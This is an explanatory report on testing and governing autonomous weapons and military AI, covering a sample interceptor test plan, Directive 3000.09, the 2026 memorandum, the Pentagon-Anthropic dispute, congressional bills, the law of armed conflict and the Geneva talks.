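Fielding software early makes the most sense where its mistakes are visible and reversible. If it sends shells to the wrong depot, someone will notice and can send them back, so an army could reasonably let it manage resupply after a few hundred trials. For strikes, the army can gather the same experience by running the software silently, without acting on its output.

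### A test plan for one narrow task

Suppose a coastal air base wants software to launch interceptors at attack drones approaching over the sea, without waiting for approval. The software may act only in a sector closed to civil aircraft and may launch up to ten interceptors before an officer has to renew its authority. The main danger is that the software will mistake a light aircraft that strays into the sector for an attack drone, because the two fly at about the same speed.

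The base sets two limits. The software must fire at fewer than 0.1% of harmless aircraft in the sector. If two strayed in each day, that would mean at most one mistake in 500 days. It must also miss fewer than 10% of attack drones, the share the crew misses now. Testers use all eight combinations of day or night, clear or rainy weather, and jamming or no jamming. All these figures are invented.

| Step | Result needed |
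|---|---|
| Simulation | A list of weak points, and correct predictions of later live results |
| Silent running | No launch order against 2,995 harmless flights in each condition |
| Live target drones | At most one miss in 46 attacks in each condition |
| Testers playing the enemy | No cheap trick that works repeatedly |
| Crew and software together | The crew stops 29 of 29 planted wrong launches at wartime pace |

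Silent running provides unusually good evidence for this task, because testers can wait for each aircraft to land and then confirm what it was. They could put the same sensors beside a coastal flying school. At 200 flights a day, observing the 23,960 flights would take at least 120 days, and longer if few students fly at night or in the rain. Testers would also have to include many different aircraft, since repeated flights by the same ones provide less evidence.

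The standard is strict enough that the software would need a true error rate of about one in 230,000 to have a 90% chance of passing silent running in all eight conditions. The base could instead allow one wrong launch order in each condition if it raised the number of flights per condition from 2,995 to 4,742. The live trials need 368 target drones. Software that missed 1% of them would have only about an even chance of passing in all eight conditions.

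If the crew let even one planted launch through, the base can still go ahead with delegation, but it cannot rely on their veto in its safety argument. A separate monitor blocks any launch outside the sector, after the tenth interceptor, or when two position sources disagree.

The software then recommends launches for a month. For a second month it launches unless the crew object, and after that it acts alone. It loses the authority to act alone after any launch at a harmless aircraft, any change to its code that testers have not checked, or a sharp rise in the number of objects it can't classify. If the enemy begins to use a drone shaped like a light aircraft, the crew go back to approving every launch until the testers have repeated the trials with drones of that shape.

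## Rules on human judgment and autonomous weapons

No public American rule sets how often the coastal air base's software may fire at a harmless aircraft, so the base had to choose its own limits. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version requires human judgment, realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials, but the people who apply it decide how much judgment and testing is enough.

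### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive says autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander could comply by deciding where a drone may search, for how long and for what kind of vehicle, and then having no further contact with it, provided the officials who approved the drone considered that enough human judgment.

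Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that choose their own targets, but Pentagon officials sometimes make it sound stricter. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be the Pentagon's practice, but the directive does not require it.

One practical reason for the vague wording is that the same rule has to cover a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that can search for hours. If the rule required a person to approve every shot, the gun would be useless against missiles. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the West Point study, told NOTUS that the drafters wanted the rule to adapt to new technology. But the vague wording also means that an outsider can't tell whether a weapon complies, even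 if they know exactly how it works.

The testing rules are more specific. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers can check the area limit by recording whether a drone left its area. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Controls like these might have warned the officer who readied Patriot launchers in April 2003 without realising that one would fire.

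The directive is least precise about failures. It requires forces to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The text gives no numbers, but its drafters expected someone to set them, since they made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

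### Which weapons need senior approval

Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research under secretary joins them for the first, and the acquisition under secretary joins them for the second. They check the design, the test plans or results, the training and the legal review. The table applies the rules to some typical cases.

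| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a ship that the crew selected | Not required |
| Automatic gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles and that a sailor can stop | Not required |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed ship at sea, with an operator able to stop it | Not required |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Not required |
| Drone that searches an area and selects vehicles to destroy | Required |
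| Armed robot that selects people to shoot | Required |

The exemptions for defensive guns cover attacks that leave no time for approval. They apply only if the weapon is meant to attack equipment, not people, and an operator can stop it. The air base's interceptors would be exempt as long as its crew could veto a launch. They would need senior approval before the software could act with nobody able to intervene.

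Exempt weapons still have to pass tests, and they can kill people by mistake. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were deployed to shoot down missiles, and an operator could stop them, so a similar system would probably be exempt today. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, but the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18 died because Patriot misidentified their aircraft.

A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't define how large a change is substantial, so each time a developer retrains a model, people can disagree about whether the weapon needs another review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

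The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although a flash war would most likely start on computer networks. It also does not cover advisory software such as Maven, which can help decide which buildings a force attacks without passing the review that a drone with a small warhead would need. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

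### From the January strategy to the June memorandum

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force. Its measurable standards were for speed, such as the 30-day target for fielding new commercial models, and it set no matching limit on errors.

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the doctrine opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. Under the doctrine, AI would reportedly initiate actions while people monitor it. How much this changes depends on which actions AI may initiate. Software that redirects a drone's camera by itself saves time at little risk, but software that starts a strike makes an engagement decision. The people monitoring it are not even on the loop if they cannot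 stop it in time.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable. Reliability means performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which is close to an engineer's definition but includes no acceptable failure rate. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it when needed. A human on the loop could do both, so the memorandum does not require a person to approve each action.

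The memorandum also asked for standard test methods within 120 days and for plans that include an AI test range. These could eventually produce the missing numbers. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the deadline for the directive itself was too short. His office asked Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire caused both by weapons and by the recommendations of decision-support software.

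The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest known public version, although the forces may have newer internal instructions. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about the revision, because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. Wanting weapons that work is a good reason for the military to test whether they hit their targets, but a weaker reason to test how often they attack the wrong ones, since users can find those errors harder to see.

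The June memorandum may also have removed a rule that did require a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes a White House framework that prohibited using AI to take a person out of the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The framework accompanied a 2024 memorandum, and the June memorandum rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. A replacement policy and a classified annex were due in September, and either could restore the rule.

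### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the team until 7 January to nominate a commander and until 1 October 2027 to bring the command to initial readiness.

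The name suggests more autonomy than the plan necessarily involves, because the command would bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes, and many drones have a pilot on the ground. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones. A commander can measure speed and cost, but the mission statement has no comparable goal for limiting mistaken attacks.

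A new unified command needs Congress's approval, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has if Congress doesn't legislate. He wants the command to have some of the powers of an armed service, which could include buying weapons. The same headquarters might then both develop a weapon and want to use it as soon as possible, which would make independent testing more important.

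The effect of existing guidelines depends heavily on whether busy project teams follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding. The survey also covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the share of all projects with misaligned requirements could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

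### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block a military AI system that troops depend on. It also requires them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it permits exceptions of up to a year. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over what the company would allow its Claude models to do.

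According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei objects to the second use because he thinks today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, though he accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Language models give inconsistent answers in tests, which lends his view some support, and a developer may also know about failures that its customers have not yet seen. But a model too erratic to choose targets in a town might be reliable enough to steer a decoy, so "not reliable enough", like "appropriate", cannot be measured until someone specifies a task and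 an acceptable error rate.

The Pentagon's case is mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude, and it would still apply if Claude never made a mistake. Voters can remove a president, and a commander answers to superiors for an unlawful strike, but neither voters nor commanders control a company's usage policy. Troops would also be in danger if a supplier could switch off their software during a battle.

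The argument is stronger against a remote switch than against a limit written into a contract. A commander who knows beforehand that a model is not available for a certain weapon can buy another model, but one who finds out during an attack cannot. The memorandum's wording may not clearly distinguish the two cases. If a model declines a request because of how its developer trained it, officials could treat the refusal as the company blocking the model's use.

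The Pentagon and Anthropic may disagree less in practice than in their arguments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. Most such weapons would also need senior approval under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon could therefore argue that Anthropic's limit is unnecessary. Anthropic could reply that the directive specifies no failure rate, allows waivers and is under revision.

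Google reportedly accepted a compromise in April. Fudan University, citing a Reuters account of reporting by The Information, describes a classified contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract stipulates that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Here too, the effect of the restriction depends on what "appropriate" means and who decides. Fudan's analysis adds that the military uses several suppliers at once, which makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own policy.

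By May 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in what CNN called a "messy legal battle". A court can decide whether the government treated the company lawfully, but it is much less likely to measure how often a model would choose the wrong target, so the model's reliability would remain an open question whoever won.

### The House and Senate texts

Congress could settle some of this in the 2027 defence bill, part of the annual legislation that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Its AI provisions largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that bill as part of its draft.

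The committee tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but also to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what that responsibility would require. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to give them enough data to do so. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic used to choose targets. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own.

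An inspector could check several of these requirements, such as whether a weapon has a working stop control. None of them specifies how often an operator must use the control correctly, and NOTUS points out that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

The Senate text could still make measurement easier by creating a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Suppose a type of weapon chooses a wrong target 20 times in a year and its operators stop 18 of those attacks. A list of accidents would include only two errors, while a list that also covered near misses would include all 20 and show that operators caught 90% of them. It would still omit any error that nobody noticed. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that weapons work against an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon has this year proposed cutting that office's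 budget by two-thirds.

The House Armed Services Committee dealt more directly with decision-support software. Its version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, because lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists and operational plans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said this would be a "big change".

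It would close the gap that leaves Maven outside the directive, but the existing review process could not handle the extra work. Suppose one in ten of the Pentagon's 300 or so AI projects affects targeting, and each has a substantial update every month. Three senior officials would face 360 reviews a year, or more than one every working day. They would soon be as overloaded as the staff of a targeting cell. The Pentagon would have to reserve senior review for the most dangerous uses or let lower-ranking officials do most reviews.

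The House and Senate versions overlap. NOTUS reports that the Senate version would also require appropriate human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks. But the House version would have the Pentagon rewrite its own directive, while the Senate version would put more of the requirements into law.

Of the two texts as described, only the Senate's would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is one of the clearest rules in either text because it isn't qualified by the word "appropriate". The Senate text would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

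The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering further additions to the bill. Even a strong final text would need follow-up. The Institute for Law & AI warns that senior members of a Pentagon steering committee on AI might delegate their work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disagreements.

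### Feasible precautions

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not Congress acts, and it covers attacks planned with advisory software as well as attacks by autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

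"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A ship's crew with 33 seconds can do very little, and the law does not require more, but a staff choosing a building weeks ahead can do a great deal. If an analyst needs five minutes to compare an old record with a recent photograph, ten analysts could check 1,000 buildings in a little over eight hours. It is therefore hard to argue that checking the school in Minab was not feasible.

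Better software can therefore increase what the law requires of commanders. When only people could compare photographs, a commander with a small staff might reasonably have left some old records unchecked. Having a small staff is a much weaker excuse once a program can compare all the photographs overnight.

The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. If an army attacked 1,000 people to whom its software gave a calibrated 90% chance of being fighters, about 100 of them would be civilians. No single threshold would suit every attack, because the time available and the chance of getting better evidence also matter. Governments have sometimes adopted stricter standards as policy. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that a drone strike outside a war zone would kill no civilians, but it didn't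 define that standard as a number.

The law also does not assign particular steps of the kill chain to people. It holds commanders responsible for their decisions, but CNN reports that it places no explicit limits on where they may use AI. After a strike, an investigator can assign blame by asking whether the commander took reasonable precautions, but that test does not set a maximum error rate for developers to meet before the software enters service.

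### Allied, Chinese and Russian positions

America's allies use similar wording. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight", from a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication. A 2022 British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for testing AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, much as the Pentagon's principles do.

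None of these documents gives a minimum review time or an error rate, so allies in one headquarters may not find out that they disagree until they handle the same case. A British officer might want to see the image behind a target nomination, while an American colleague might think it enough that a commander set the search area. The Cove suggests settling this at lower levels of command and offers five draft procedures for units, which formal doctrine does not yet cover.

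China has said it supports a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers to the United Nations in 2018 and 2022, it described the weapons it would prohibit as ones that act without human control at any stage, cannot be stopped after launch, strike indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways people do not expect. A drone with a working stop button would fall outside that description even if it chose all its own targets. An inspector could look for a stop button, but finding one would reveal little about whether anyone would press it in time.

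Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new binding treaty. It accepts that people should keep control of weapons but wants each state to decide how. Its stated position is close to the American one, because the Pentagon also leaves the level of judgment to its own officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, mainly for ethical reasons.

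### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these proposals mainly in Geneva, under a UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. Under a mandate agreed in 2023, a group of government experts was to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons and report to a review conference due in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

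Many states favour a two-part treaty that would ban autonomous weapons nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting how long they operate, how large an area they cover and what they may attack. Such limits would be easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. If a rule allowed a drone to search for no more than 30 minutes within five kilometres of a chosen point, a tester could measure whether it complied, though the rule would not limit the share of wrong targets inside that circle.

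The experts in Geneva work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, with 166 states in favour and three (Russia, Belarus and North Korea) against. A majority of the Assembly could start treaty negotiations without the states that object, as happened with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it could not make Russia sign the result. Even if the experts agreed on a list of elements, it would not bind anyone until governments had turned it into a treaty and ratified it.
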